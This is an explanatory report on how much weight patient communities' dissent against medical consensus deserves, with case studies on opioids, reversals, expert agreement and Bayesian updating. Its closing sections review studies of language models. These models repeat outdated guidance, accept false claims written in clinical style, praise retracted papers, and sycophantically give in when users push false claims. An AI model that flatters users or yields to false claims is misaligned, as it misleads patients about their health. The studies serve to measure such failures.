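In these cases, the kind of claim a patient community made was a fairly good sign of whether it was right. Three of the four claims about harm held up, but only one of the five about benefit and none of the three about cause did. An assistant can also use this sign immediately, because the kind of claim is usually clear from the user's question.

Pentamidine is the exception among the claims of benefit. Its supporters relied on community-run studies, not on how patients felt after taking it.

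The vaccine claim is the exception among the claims of harm. A person can stop and restart an antidepressant and compare, but a parent cannot withdraw a vaccine to see whether a child's autism goes away. Parents could not observe the cause of autism any better than people with ME/CFS could observe whether XMRV caused their illness. So it is more useful to ask whether patients could observe the harm and connect it to the treatment themselves than to ask only whether the claim is about a harm.

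### The evidence behind the consensus

When doctors were wrong, they usually had little evidence on the exact point in dispute. Antidepressant trials were short, many mesh devices went on sale without new trials, and in spring 2020 nobody could have followed COVID-19 patients for a year. By contrast, the consensus on HIV and on vaccines rested on several independent kinds of study, any one of which could have contradicted it.

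Early AZT shows that even a randomised, placebo-controlled trial can mislead if it ends too soon.

The vein procedure for MS is an exception in the other direction. In 2010 neurologists were right to doubt the procedure, even though they had no controlled trial of it. Saying that nobody has shown a treatment works requires much less evidence than saying it is safe, as surgeons were telling women about mesh. An assistant should therefore check what the consensus asserts before checking the quality of the evidence.

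### Trials and scientific allies

A patient community's willingness to have its claims tested is a better sign of how quickly it will correct a mistake than of whether it has made one. People who expect to be right have reason to welcome a test, even if they are mistaken. AIDS activists helped to run trials, and ME/CFS patients fought to get the PACE data. MS campaigners also lobbied for trials, and ALS patients set up their own study of lithium, but both of these groups were wrong about the treatment.

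How campaigners respond to an unwelcome result is more informative. Campaigners against vaccines proposed a new suspected cause each time studies ruled out the last one. Critics of the PACE trial also rejected its findings, but they identified a specific flaw, and their recalculation showed that the flaw had affected the findings.

Support from a scientist is weak evidence for a claim, because nearly every claim in the table had some. Duesberg was a prominent virologist, Zamboni was a professor of surgery, and the XMRV paper appeared in *Science*. Stronger evidence comes when people with no stake in a claim, or a stake against it, come to accept it, as Wendy Burn did on antidepressant withdrawal. Zamboni, by contrast, concluded from his own trial that doctors could not recommend his procedure. The exception is long COVID, which patients described within months of the first cases. Few researchers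 had studied it by then, so a lack of scientific allies meant little.

Surviving a test is the best sign that a claim is right, though this is partly true by definition, since the verdicts in the table rest largely on tests. One success is not enough. The early AZT claim passed its first trial and the XMRV claim passed peer review, but both failed when other teams checked them. A test also has to address the claim being made, which the short antidepressant trials did not do.

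### Money, and the case of opioids

The fact that one side profits from a claim does not show that the claim is false. Clinics charged MS patients for the vein procedure, and lawyers preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers paid Wakefield, but AZT's manufacturer also profited from the claim that HIV causes AIDS, which is true. The history of opioid painkillers in the United States is a better test of whether profit is a useful warning sign, because companies stood to profit from two claims made on behalf of pain patients, and only one of them held up.

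Opioids relieve pain but can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022) reports that opioid prescriptions rose fourfold between 1999 and 2010, and that overdose deaths involving prescription opioids also rose roughly fourfold. Evidence that the drugs help for more than a year was very limited, because most placebo-controlled trials had lasted less than six weeks.

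During those years, groups that spoke for pain patients argued that doctors prescribed too little. In the memo *Findings from the Investigation of Opioid Manufacturers' Financial Relationships*, US senators Grassley and Wyden (2020) traced about $65 million from opioid manufacturers and related companies to tax-exempt organisations, including patient groups and medical societies. Purdue Pharma gave about $3.6 million to one of them, the American Pain Foundation, between 1997 and 2012. In its 1998 business plan, the foundation aimed to reduce the share of Americans who thought it was easy to become addicted to pain medicine. In 2007 a Purdue official reviewed the foundation's draft talking points and suggested adding a "moral obligation to treat suffering". A foundation employee changed the text accordingly.

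Purdue also paid $2.1 million to the Joint Commission, which sets standards for American health care. The commission's pain guide for clinicians said there was "no evidence that addiction is a significant issue" when patients receive opioids for pain. A doctor who distrusted the foundation because of its funding could have turned to the commission and read much the same thing.

In 2016 the CDC published its first guideline on opioids for chronic pain, which encouraged more cautious prescribing. Researchers examined how organisations had responded to the draft. About 80% had supported it, but opposition was much more common among those with financial ties to opioid manufacturers, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Some Doctors’ Groups Blocked Opioid Reform*. The link does not prove that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may fund groups that already agree with them. The researchers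 were not neutral either, as two of them had written to the CDC to declare their "unqualified support" for the guideline.

Patients' complaints then changed. The guideline advised doctors to consider reducing a patient's dose when the benefits no longer outweighed the harms. States, insurers and pharmacies turned this voluntary advice into fixed limits, and some doctors cut doses rapidly or dismissed patients. Patients reported withdrawal, worse pain and suicidal thoughts. FDA (2019) warned that it had received reports of serious harm, including suicide, after opioids were stopped suddenly or doses were cut rapidly. O'Reilly's *How the CDC’s opioid prescribing guidance went astray* reports that three of the guideline's authors said others had misused it in ways that could harm patients.

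Studies of insurance records mostly supported the patients. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) compared 199,836 people who had been on stable opioid doses and showed no sign of misuse. Over about the next ten months, 1.10% of those whose doses were reduced had an overdose, a suicide attempt or recorded suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.96% of those whose doses stayed the same. That is about one extra event for every 670 dose reductions. The rate after an abrupt stop was higher, at 1.28%, but so few people stopped abruptly that chance could explain the difference.

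In *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) had expected the risks to fall in the long run. They compared the same 19,377 patients before their dose reduction began and one to two years after. Overdose or withdrawal was 1.57 times as frequent afterwards, and mental health crises were 1.52 times as frequent. But patients who stopped opioids completely had no clear increase in overdoses, while the overdose rate nearly doubled among those who ended up close to their original dose. A failed reduction may therefore have been more dangerous than the smaller dose itself.

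A later study, *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* (Zhou, Pak and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite among 12,866 patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system with a programme to help people reduce opioids safely. Those who began to reduce their dose within three months had about half the overdose rate of the others. Only 75 patients had an overdose, so the estimate is rough. The patients in the study had only recently begun long-term high-dose treatment, so the result is weak evidence about people whose doctors cut a dose they had taken for years. Prescription records also don't show whether a patient agreed to the reduction, so none of the three studies could isolate forced reductions.

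In the 2022 guideline, Dowell and colleagues accepted that misapplying the earlier guideline had contributed to untreated pain, withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behaviour. They wrote that clinicians should not treat the recommendations as inflexible standards.

Opioid manufacturers stood to gain if patients stayed on high doses, so their interests favoured both the early claim that addiction was rarely a concern and the later claim that abrupt cuts were hurting people. The first claim was badly wrong, but the second was largely right. Patients could observe the harm from abrupt cuts in themselves, and agencies that wanted less prescribing confirmed it. Industry funding therefore justifies looking for confirmation from people without the same interest, but not rejecting a claim outright.

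Industry funding is also too common to be much of a guide. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*, a systematic review, found that 62% of patient organisations reported money from the health industry in a typical questionnaire survey, compared with 75% in surveys of the groups' websites. How much a group depends on the money matters more. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare* reports that most groups are not financially dependent on industry, but there are exceptions. Industry supplied 98% of the 2022 funding of the International Alliance of Patients' Organizations, according to *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement*.

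### How often established practice turns out to be wrong

It would help to know how often medical consensus is wrong before looking at any of these signs. Two large counts seem to show this, but both are easy to misread.

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2001 and 2010 and identified 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than a lesser treatment, a result the researchers called a medical reversal. Another 138 (38%) reaffirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* later extended the search to *JAMA* and *The Lancet* and listed 396 reversals.

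This does not mean that 40% of established practices are useless, because investigators rarely spend years testing a treatment that nobody doubts, and a leading journal may prefer a surprising result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 established practices do not work. If researchers test half of those 100, because doubts have arisen, but only 5% of the other 900, they will run 50 trials of practices that don't work and 45 of practices that do. More than half the trials will end in reversal, although only a tenth of the practices are useless.

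The reversal rate also varies with the journals sampled. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found 64 reversals among 495 randomised trials of established practice, or 13%. Cancer doctors may choose better treatments, or researchers may have less doubt about the treatments they test, but the counts cannot show which explanation is right.

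Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022), in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, asked how much good evidence there is for treatments. They drew a random sample of 2,428 Cochrane reviews and found 1,567 treatments that reviewers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care, and whose evidence they had rated with GRADE. Only 158 (10.1%) had high-certainty evidence on the main outcome, and 87 (5.6%) also had a statistically significant benefit and a favourable verdict from the reviewers. For 58% of the treatments, the best rating on any outcome was low or very low.

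A treatment with low-certainty evidence may work well, though the paper's title could lead a reader to think that about 94% of treatments fail. Howick and colleagues acknowledge that GRADE may be too strict and that many patients would reasonably accept moderate certainty. The sample may also omit some of medicine's best treatments, because nobody needs a systematic review to see that a dramatically effective drug works.

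Neither study gives the chance that a given consensus is wrong, because Prasad's team counted trials and Howick's counted treatments in reviews, not consensus positions. Researchers often agree that a treatment is unproven, and then a "low" rating confirms the consensus. Many disputed claims, such as whether HIV causes AIDS, are not about a treatment's benefit. A person who cites the 40% figure to question vaccine safety is applying a number about treatment benefit to a different kind of question.

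In Howick's data, reviewers had quantified any harm for only 577 of the 1,567 treatments (37%), and just 33 of those estimates had high-certainty evidence. Researchers study harms less often and less well than benefits. This helps explain why patients were right about harm more often than about benefit. It also suggests that "studies have not found this side effect" may mean that few studies tested for it.

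### Why famous cases are a poor sample

The 13 claims in the table are not a random sample either. People remember AIDS activism because it changed drug trials, and Wakefield because measles returned. A patient group that was wrong about a vitamin and dropped the idea would leave little trace, and so would one that reported a rash and saw the manufacturer add it to the leaflet a year later. The table could therefore make patient communities look more or less reliable than they are, depending on whether more errors or more successes have been forgotten. Nobody knows which, so the figure of three of four claims about harm is not an estimate of how often such claims are right.

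Some of the signs may also fit these 13 cases by luck, because they were chosen after the outcomes were known. The kind of claim patients make is a more credible sign than the others because it also follows from what patients can and cannot observe for themselves, which does not depend on these cases.

A proper estimate would need a census of patient claims, and none appears to exist. Researchers would have to choose a past date, such as 1 January 2005, and list every medical claim that patient organisations were then making on their websites, in petitions and in submissions to regulators. They would record the consensus and the certainty of evidence on each claim at that date, without looking at what happened next. A second team would then judge how each claim had fared after 20 years, including the many that nobody had tested.

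## How far dissent should move an estimate, and what else should decide the advice

There is no complete record of patient claims, so an assistant cannot look up how often complaints like a new one prove right. It still has to decide how much the complaint should lower its confidence in the experts, and what to advise in the meantime.

### When agreement among experts is evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

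All five can mislead. A novice can rarely check technical premises, though she may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can seem better informed than he is, and a language model can write a fluent defence of either side. Credentials did not distinguish Duesberg from the virologists who disagreed with him. On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may arise because companies choose more promising drugs to study.

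Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust. Few people can now check a forecast of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can. Medical theories also lead to predictions that outsiders can check later. For example, if HIV drugs were poisons, they would raise the death rate. Testing a theory this way is safer than relying on its proponent's record, since Michael Callen was right about pentamidine but wrong about HIV.

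The number of experts who agree matters only if they had good reasons to agree. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that a consensus is likely to reflect knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He sets three conditions:

- The experts share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms.
- Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion.
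- The experts are socially diverse, including in who pays them.

Miller illustrates the last condition with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Many kinds of study support it, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded them all. The industry's money is now a better explanation for the agreement, even though the studies have not changed. Something similar happened with opioids. Purdue had paid the American Pain Foundation and the Joint Commission, and both played down addiction.

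For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when in fact bacteria cause many of them. Miller points to several reasons why the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist's 1954 paper seemed to refute the bacterial theory, the stomach seemed too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These different pressures all favoured the same wrong answer, so even experts with different motives can agree on a mistake. The consensus that vaccines do not cause autism meets Miller's conditions much better.

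A few dissenting experts do not undo a consensus. Suppose each of 100 experts independently has a 95% chance of accepting a well-supported claim. The chance that all 100 accept it is 0.6%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. An assistant that searches for a qualified dissenter will therefore usually find one, whether or not the consensus is right.

### Expertise that comes from experience

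Fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear disaster contaminated hill pastures in Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists were reluctant to take advice from the local farmers, who knew a great deal about the sheep and about how rainwater behaved on the hills. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, reject the term "lay expertise" for such knowledge and regard the farmers as experts who lacked certificates.

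Collins and Evans say the farmers had *contributory* expertise, which means they knew enough to add to the science. They lacked *interactional* expertise, which is enough command of the scientists' language to discuss the problem with them. AIDS activists had more influence once they learned that language. *Defending Expertise*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts the activists' experience of the illness as contributory expertise too.

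Collins and Evans suggest that groups like the farmers need translators. An AI assistant could do some of this translating, for example by telling a patient that the "crash" she has after a short walk resembles what researchers call post-exertional malaise, a term her doctor is more likely to recognise.

Collins and Evans point out that experience alone does not make someone an expert, since an astrologer may have drawn up thousands of charts. But they admit they have "almost nothing to say" about which fields deserve a hearing, so their theory does not settle some of the hardest cases. For example, doctors who prescribe months of antibiotics for chronic Lyme disease have plenty of experience but no comparison group.

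The theory also lowers the standing of many scientists. Collins and Evans treat a scientist who speaks outside her own speciality as an ordinary member of the public. On their view, even a distinguished heart surgeon who doubts vaccines is not an expert dissenter.

### Respect without credulity

Patients can have relevant knowledge and still not be believed. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term *epistemic injustice* for a wrong done to someone as a knower. In testimonial injustice, its main form, a listener gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice against the speaker's group. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Crichton, Carel and Kidd, 2017) retells Fricker's example of a white police officer who stops a Black driver and wrongly doubts that the car is his. Another form, hermeneutical injustice, arises when people struggle to understand or explain their experience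 because society lacks the concepts for it. In early 2020, people who had not recovered from COVID-19 had no name for their condition until patients named it.

*ME/CFS and the emotional toll of persistent disbelief* describes the argument that people with ME/CFS are especially vulnerable to both forms. There is some evidence of prejudice. *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare* (Byrne, 2020) mentions a family doctor who preferred patients with irritable bowel syndrome because they were less "heartsinky", meaning less likely to exasperate and defeat their doctor.

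Byrne nevertheless thinks critics find injustice too readily. A doctor who takes a long time to diagnose ME/CFS may be ruling out other illnesses. When one doctor worried that the label could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy", critics took this as a sign of prejudice, but it could equally have been concern for the patient.

Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, found no study measuring how common epistemic injustice in healthcare is. They discuss a young man on a psychiatric ward who said he was related to the Soviet leader. The staff thought this was a delusion, but it was true. By Fricker's definition, the mistake was a testimonial injustice only if prejudice caused it. The staff may have made an honest error about a very unusual claim, though they would still have done better to check.

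An assistant can take patients seriously without accepting their explanations. Byrne cites the psychiatrist Ronald Pies, who recommends "respect, but not credulity" because a patient's own "theory of the case" may be wrong or incomplete. If a user says that she has been exhausted since a tick bite and therefore has chronic Lyme disease, an assistant can accept the exhaustion and the bite while leaving the cause open. Byrne also doubts that patients are always the best judges even of their own experience, since people with depression may realise only later how lonely they were. This is a good reason to ask more questions, though it gives little reason to doubt that someone is in pain.

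### The arithmetic of dissent

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change that new evidence should make:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that the consensus is wrong, judged before taking into account that patients have organised against it. The posterior odds take that into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely patients are to organise against the consensus if it is wrong than if it is right.

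Suppose patients organise against 60% of treatments that cause lasting harm and 20% of those that do not (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3. If an assistant was 95% confident in a consensus that a treatment is safe, the odds that the consensus was wrong were 5:95, or 1:19. Organised dissent triples those odds to 3:19, so the assistant's confidence falls to 19 ÷ 22, or about 86%. If its confidence was only 60%, the odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1, and its confidence falls to about 33%.

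So the same dissent is a modest reason for doubt in one case and enough to reverse the assistant's view in the other. The table includes more invented values.

| Confidence in the consensus before | After dissent with a ratio of 1.1 | With a ratio of 3 | With a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 66% |
| 60% | 58% | 33% | 13% |

The likelihood ratio depends on how often patients would organise even if the consensus were right. By coincidence, many parents will notice the first signs of autism soon after a vaccination. If that alone would produce a campaign 90% of the time, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, and the campaign is almost no evidence against the consensus. Coincidence is much less likely to explain withdrawal symptoms that return each time a patient stops a drug, so reports of them have a higher ratio. Testimonial injustice,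 in these terms, means treating a report's ratio as closer to 1 than it is.

If dissent lowers an assistant's confidence in a consensus, the absence of dissent must raise it. With the invented figures, patients stay quiet about 40% of harmful treatments and 80% of harmless ones, so silence would raise an assistant's confidence that a treatment is harmless from 60% to 75%. An assistant must also avoid counting the same complaints twice. If its 60% already took patients' reports into account, it should not lower the figure again when a user mentions the patients' campaign.

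An assistant that becomes less confident in the consensus should not automatically become more confident in the patients' own theory. For example, evidence against the idea that inactivity sustains ME/CFS was not evidence that the virus XMRV caused the illness, because both ideas could be wrong.

### Why a thousand posts are not a thousand observations

Treating patients' posts as independent reports would move an assistant's estimate far too much, because the ratios of independent reports multiply. Two reports with a ratio of 3 have a combined ratio of 9, and ten have a combined ratio of 59,049, which would be enough to cut an assistant's confidence in a consensus from 95% to about 0.03%.

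As Goldman correctly argues, the second report's ratio should compare the probability of that report, *given the first*, if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a forum member has a 40% chance of repeating a popular post, whether or not the post is right. The ratio is then 40 ÷ 40, or 1, so the repetition adds no evidence. In Goldman's extreme case, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone.

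Few forums are that bad, but their members read the same threads and articles and learn from them which symptoms to look for. An assistant can add to the problem by telling thousands of users about a suspected side effect. More of them will then notice and report it, and their reports will be less independent than those from people who had never heard of it.

Expert opinions can depend on one another in the same way. If ten medical societies endorse a drug because of the same trial, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that trial.

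Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the central principle of Goldman's argument is not true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower might add some information, for instance by having chosen carefully whom to follow. Miller objects that scientists who share work and criticise one another are far from independent, yet often reach better conclusions than they would alone. He cares more about whether the evidence is varied than whether the people are isolated. The patients and researchers who reanalysed the PACE trial worked together, which made their result stronger.

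Goldman can accept part of Miller's point, because he allows that someone who checks a claim for flaws before agreeing adds evidence. A forum member who stops and restarts a drug to test what she has read does something similar. An assistant should therefore give a forum's dissent one overall likelihood ratio, and raise it when reports predate the publicity, come from separate communities, or include tests like hers.

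### From belief to advice

Whether a treatment is probably safe and whether to take it now are different questions, because the possible mistakes can have very different costs.

Suppose a drug relieves a mild complaint, and a study due in six months will show whether it causes a lasting disability. An assistant was 95% confident that the drug does not cause the disability, but organised reports from patients have lowered its confidence to 86%. If the patients are right, the drug disables one new user in 50 within months. One user considers the disability 500 times as bad as six more months of the complaint. All these figures are invented.

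The expected harm of starting now is the chance that the patients are right, times 1/50, times 500. The harm of waiting is 1 on the same scale.

| | Chance that the patients are right | Expected harm of starting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reports | 5% | 0.5 | 1 |
| After the reports | 14% | 1.4 | 1 |

The assistant should still believe the drug is probably safe, but it should now warn the user and suggest waiting. The advice changes once the chance of harm passes 10%, long before the patients' claim becomes more likely than not. If no study were under way, the case for waiting would be weaker, because the user would put up with the complaint and learn nothing by waiting.

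Now suppose the same drug treats an infection that kills ten of every 100 untreated patients and two of every 100 treated ones. Treating 100 people would prevent eight deaths and, if the patients are right about the disability, disable two people. An assistant that fully believed the patients should still recommend the treatment and tell people about the risk. South Africa faced a similar choice in 1999. AZT did have toxic effects, as Mbeki said, but it also protected many babies from HIV.

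Warnings can also cause harm. Someone who reads that antidepressants can cause severe withdrawal may stop taking them abruptly, which makes withdrawal more likely. Advice to reduce the dose slowly with a doctor's help has little downside, even if severe withdrawal turns out to be rare.

Patients also have a say in how much a harm matters, even if they are wrong about the facts. Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have had the owners' stake in the decision, but the farmers would still have had the expertise. A patient has both a stake and experience. She may be wrong about whether a drug is dangerous and still be the best person to say how much a disability would matter to her. Her preferences should count for less when other people bear the risk, as they do when a parent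 delays a measles vaccination.

### Unknown ratios and manufactured dissent

The most serious objection to the arithmetic is that hardly anyone knows the likelihood ratio. Goldman concedes that a novice's grounds for judging how reliable and independent people are may be very weak. An assistant that reported a precise figure such as 86% would be presenting a guess as a measurement.

A rough range is often enough, though. In the mild complaint example, the advice changes if the ratio is above about 2.1, so the assistant only needs to judge whether it is. In the infection example, no ratio would change the advice. If the plausible range spans the threshold, the assistant doesn't know enough to recommend either course firmly, and the user's own view of the downsides should carry more weight.

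A company, a government or a few campaigners can also manufacture dissent by setting up organisations, paying for studies and posting under many names, whether or not their claim is true. The more easily they can do this, the closer the ratio gets to 1. According to Times Higher Education's *Are We All Scientific Experts Now?, by Harry Collins*, Collins accuses Mbeki of creating a "fake scientific controversy" over HIV treatment by using discredited science selectively. A paper hosted on Cardiff University's website warns that counterfeit controversies can delay policy, and proposes four sociological criteria for telling them from genuine ones.

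But an assistant that dismissed every organised campaign as manufactured would have dismissed ACT UP and Sling the Mesh. It would also give manufacturers an easy way to discredit true complaints. It is more useful to ask which evidence would exist without the campaign. A campaign can inflate its membership or the number of posts about a harm, but it would be much harder to fake hospital records, made before the campaign began, of surgeons removing mesh that had worn through patients' tissue.

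## What AI assistants do now when guidance is disputed or has changed

An assistant that weighs patients' dissent has to start from what experts currently believe. Researchers have tested whether language models keep up when expert opinion changes, and whether a claim's style, an insistent user or a clinic's marketing can mislead them. Nearly all the questions in these tests had an agreed answer, so the results apply only indirectly to real disputes.

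### Old verdicts in the training text

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane reviewers had changed their verdict. In 2011, for example, reviewers said they needed better trials to know whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help a little. The researchers asked eight models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Answering from memory, the models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, did so 39% of the time.

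These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that guessed at random among three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, which is stronger evidence. In a larger set of 16,501 questions, average scores were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. When the models explained their answers, they often cited reviews about ten years old.

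The likely cause is how models learn. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge collection of text, and each correction makes the actual wording slightly more probable. Common statements therefore tend to influence the model more than rare ones. Old medical advice has had years to spread through journals, news sites and patient leaflets, and many of those pages stay online after the advice changes.

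Suppose that 100 web pages a year recommended graded exercise for ME/CFS while NICE did, from 2007 to 2021, and that 100 a year have warned against it in the five years since. The training text would then contain 1,400 pages with the old advice and 500 with the new. About 74% of the pages would be out of date, even though every one of them matched NICE's advice when it appeared. (The page counts are invented.)

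Vladika and colleagues looked for this pattern in the training text of OLMo 2, one of the few models whose developers publish it. They searched for the title of each Cochrane review and found that mentions declined almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Developers can counteract this imbalance by giving recent text more weight. Meta may have done this with Llama 3.3, which could explain why the model matched the new verdicts better than the old ones, but the company has not disclosed enough to confirm it.

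The same inertia helps when an official body changes its position without new evidence, as the CDC did on vaccines and autism. A model trained on the bulk of what people have written is slow to adopt any change, whether or not it is justified.

### New guidance that models only partly adopt

Assistants that search the web do not have to rely on memory. In the Cochrane test, adding a single search result from PubMed, the main database of medical papers, improved the answers. But *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found in October that a model can have the right document and still give incomplete advice.

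The study compared successive versions of clinical guidelines and identified 1,709 changed recommendations. It then gave 14 models the old recommendation and text from the new guideline, and asked what doctors should now do. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct and included everything important in the new recommendation. The table shows four of the 14 models.

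| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully adopted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest tested | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| MedGemma 27B, trained for medicine | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, a small model | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and found that 144 did not fully adopt the guideline change. Such answers can still be safe, but the clinicians found 61 of the 144 clinically wrong. Common errors included leaving out an important condition, misstating the strength of a recommendation, and applying the advice to the wrong patients.

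Qwen3 4B kept outdated content more often when the change to a guideline was subtle, affecting only the strength or certainty of its advice (10.7% of cases), than when the guideline had added something new (3.0%). Disputes with patients often end in subtle changes. NICE's 2021 guideline on ME/CFS rules out fixed increases in activity but allows a personal programme that starts below the patient's usual level. A model could correctly report that NICE had withdrawn graded exercise but omit that starting point, which matters most to someone about to try such a programme.

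Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3 4B to prioritize the new guideline. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, but full adoption of the new guideline rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. The researchers supplied the right document, so an assistant that has to find it first could do worse.

Larger models also struggle to apply current guidelines from memory. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could work out how far the disease had progressed in 1,992 cancer cases. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 67.3% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65.6% and GPT-5.4 in 65.1%. Cancer staging is difficult, so some of these errors probably have nothing to do with changed guidance.

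Test answer keys also go out of date. When Huang and colleagues trained a small model on current cancer guidelines, its score on an older set of lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, because most of the key reflected superseded advice. A developer relying on that test would have concluded that the update made the model worse.

### Judging a claim by how it sounds

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether models notice false medical claims. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the three kinds of text they used: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors. One altered note told a patient with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk.

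Researchers put more than 3.4 million queries to 20 models. *Medical False Statements*, by Dennstädt, reports that the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. In *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, Omar told Live Science that models "evaluate whether it sounds like something a trustworthy source would say".

Clinical style probably explains only part of this gap. The researchers drew the texts from different sources, although Live Science described them as the same claims in different styles. The Reddit myths were common rumours, so the models had probably been trained on text debunking many of them. The false recommendations in the discharge notes were new, and each appeared among true statements.

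The researchers made a cleaner comparison by adding different endorsements to the same false claims. Science-Based Medicine reports that models accepted 32% of the claims when the prompt was neutral and 35% when it said a senior doctor endorsed them. But saying that many people supported a claim reduced acceptance by almost 20 percentage points.

This matters for patient communities, whose evidence is usually many people reporting the same thing. Distrusting popularity always helped in Omar's study because every claim was false, but it could also lead a model to dismiss true reports, such as those of long antidepressant withdrawal before NICE accepted them. The study included no true claims in forum language, so it cannot show how often that happens.

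The average across 20 models also overstates how often the leading assistants accepted false claims. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of them, while one small model, Gemma 3 4B, accepted more than 60%. Models further trained on medical text did worse than general ones, according to a *Lancet* comment reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. The researchers also forced the models to accept or reject each claim, with no option for uncertainty.

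False claims in journals are harder to spot by style, because a bad paper can read like a good one. Wakefield's paper on MMR and the *Science* paper on XMRV both looked like ordinary research. Their retractions are so well known that a model has probably learned about them, but most retractions get little attention. In a test described in a commentary on the BMJ blog site, researchers asked ChatGPT to analyse 217 retracted or otherwise problematic papers. ChatGPT never mentioned a retraction, and it praised some of the papers as "world-leading". An assistant with web search could avoid much of this problem by checking a paper's status before relying on it.

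### Giving in to the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, can also lead a model to give a wrong answer even if it could give the right one. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models do not reliably resist requests to write medical misinformation, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the error.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes models yield to false claims. The researchers took 500 questions with verified answers from US government health websites and wrote a plausible false claim about each. A doctor checked the claims. In some trials the user made the false claim in the first message. In others the model first answered correctly, and the user then challenged it with the false claim. The researchers also varied the user's stated profession and added invented journal articles or guidelines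 as evidence. They ran 1.2 million trials on five models with public weights.

| Condition | Gave in when the claim came first | Gave in when the user challenged a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| User was a layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| User was a doctor | 2.9% | 9.0% |
| No evidence | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| One invented source | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Several invented sources | 3.1% | 5.7% |

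The models gave in nearly three times as often when the user challenged an earlier answer. SycEval, an earlier study of three commercial models, found the opposite with questions from the same source, so the effect of timing may depend on the model or the wording.

Invented evidence made the models more likely to accept a claim in the first message, but less likely to accept one that challenged an answer they had already given. This may be because they spent more of their written reasoning examining the sources after they had answered. When they gave in, their reasoning had more often shown doubt about their first answer. Putting the verified answer in the models' instructions only slightly reduced how often they gave in to challenges, from 7.8% to 6.3%.

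The overall rate also combines very different results. When challenged by a supposed doctor, a DeepSeek model gave in 20.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B only 0.5%. The rate varied even more between questions than between models, so a test built from easy questions could make almost any model look resistant. The trials also ended after one challenge, whereas a real user can keep arguing.

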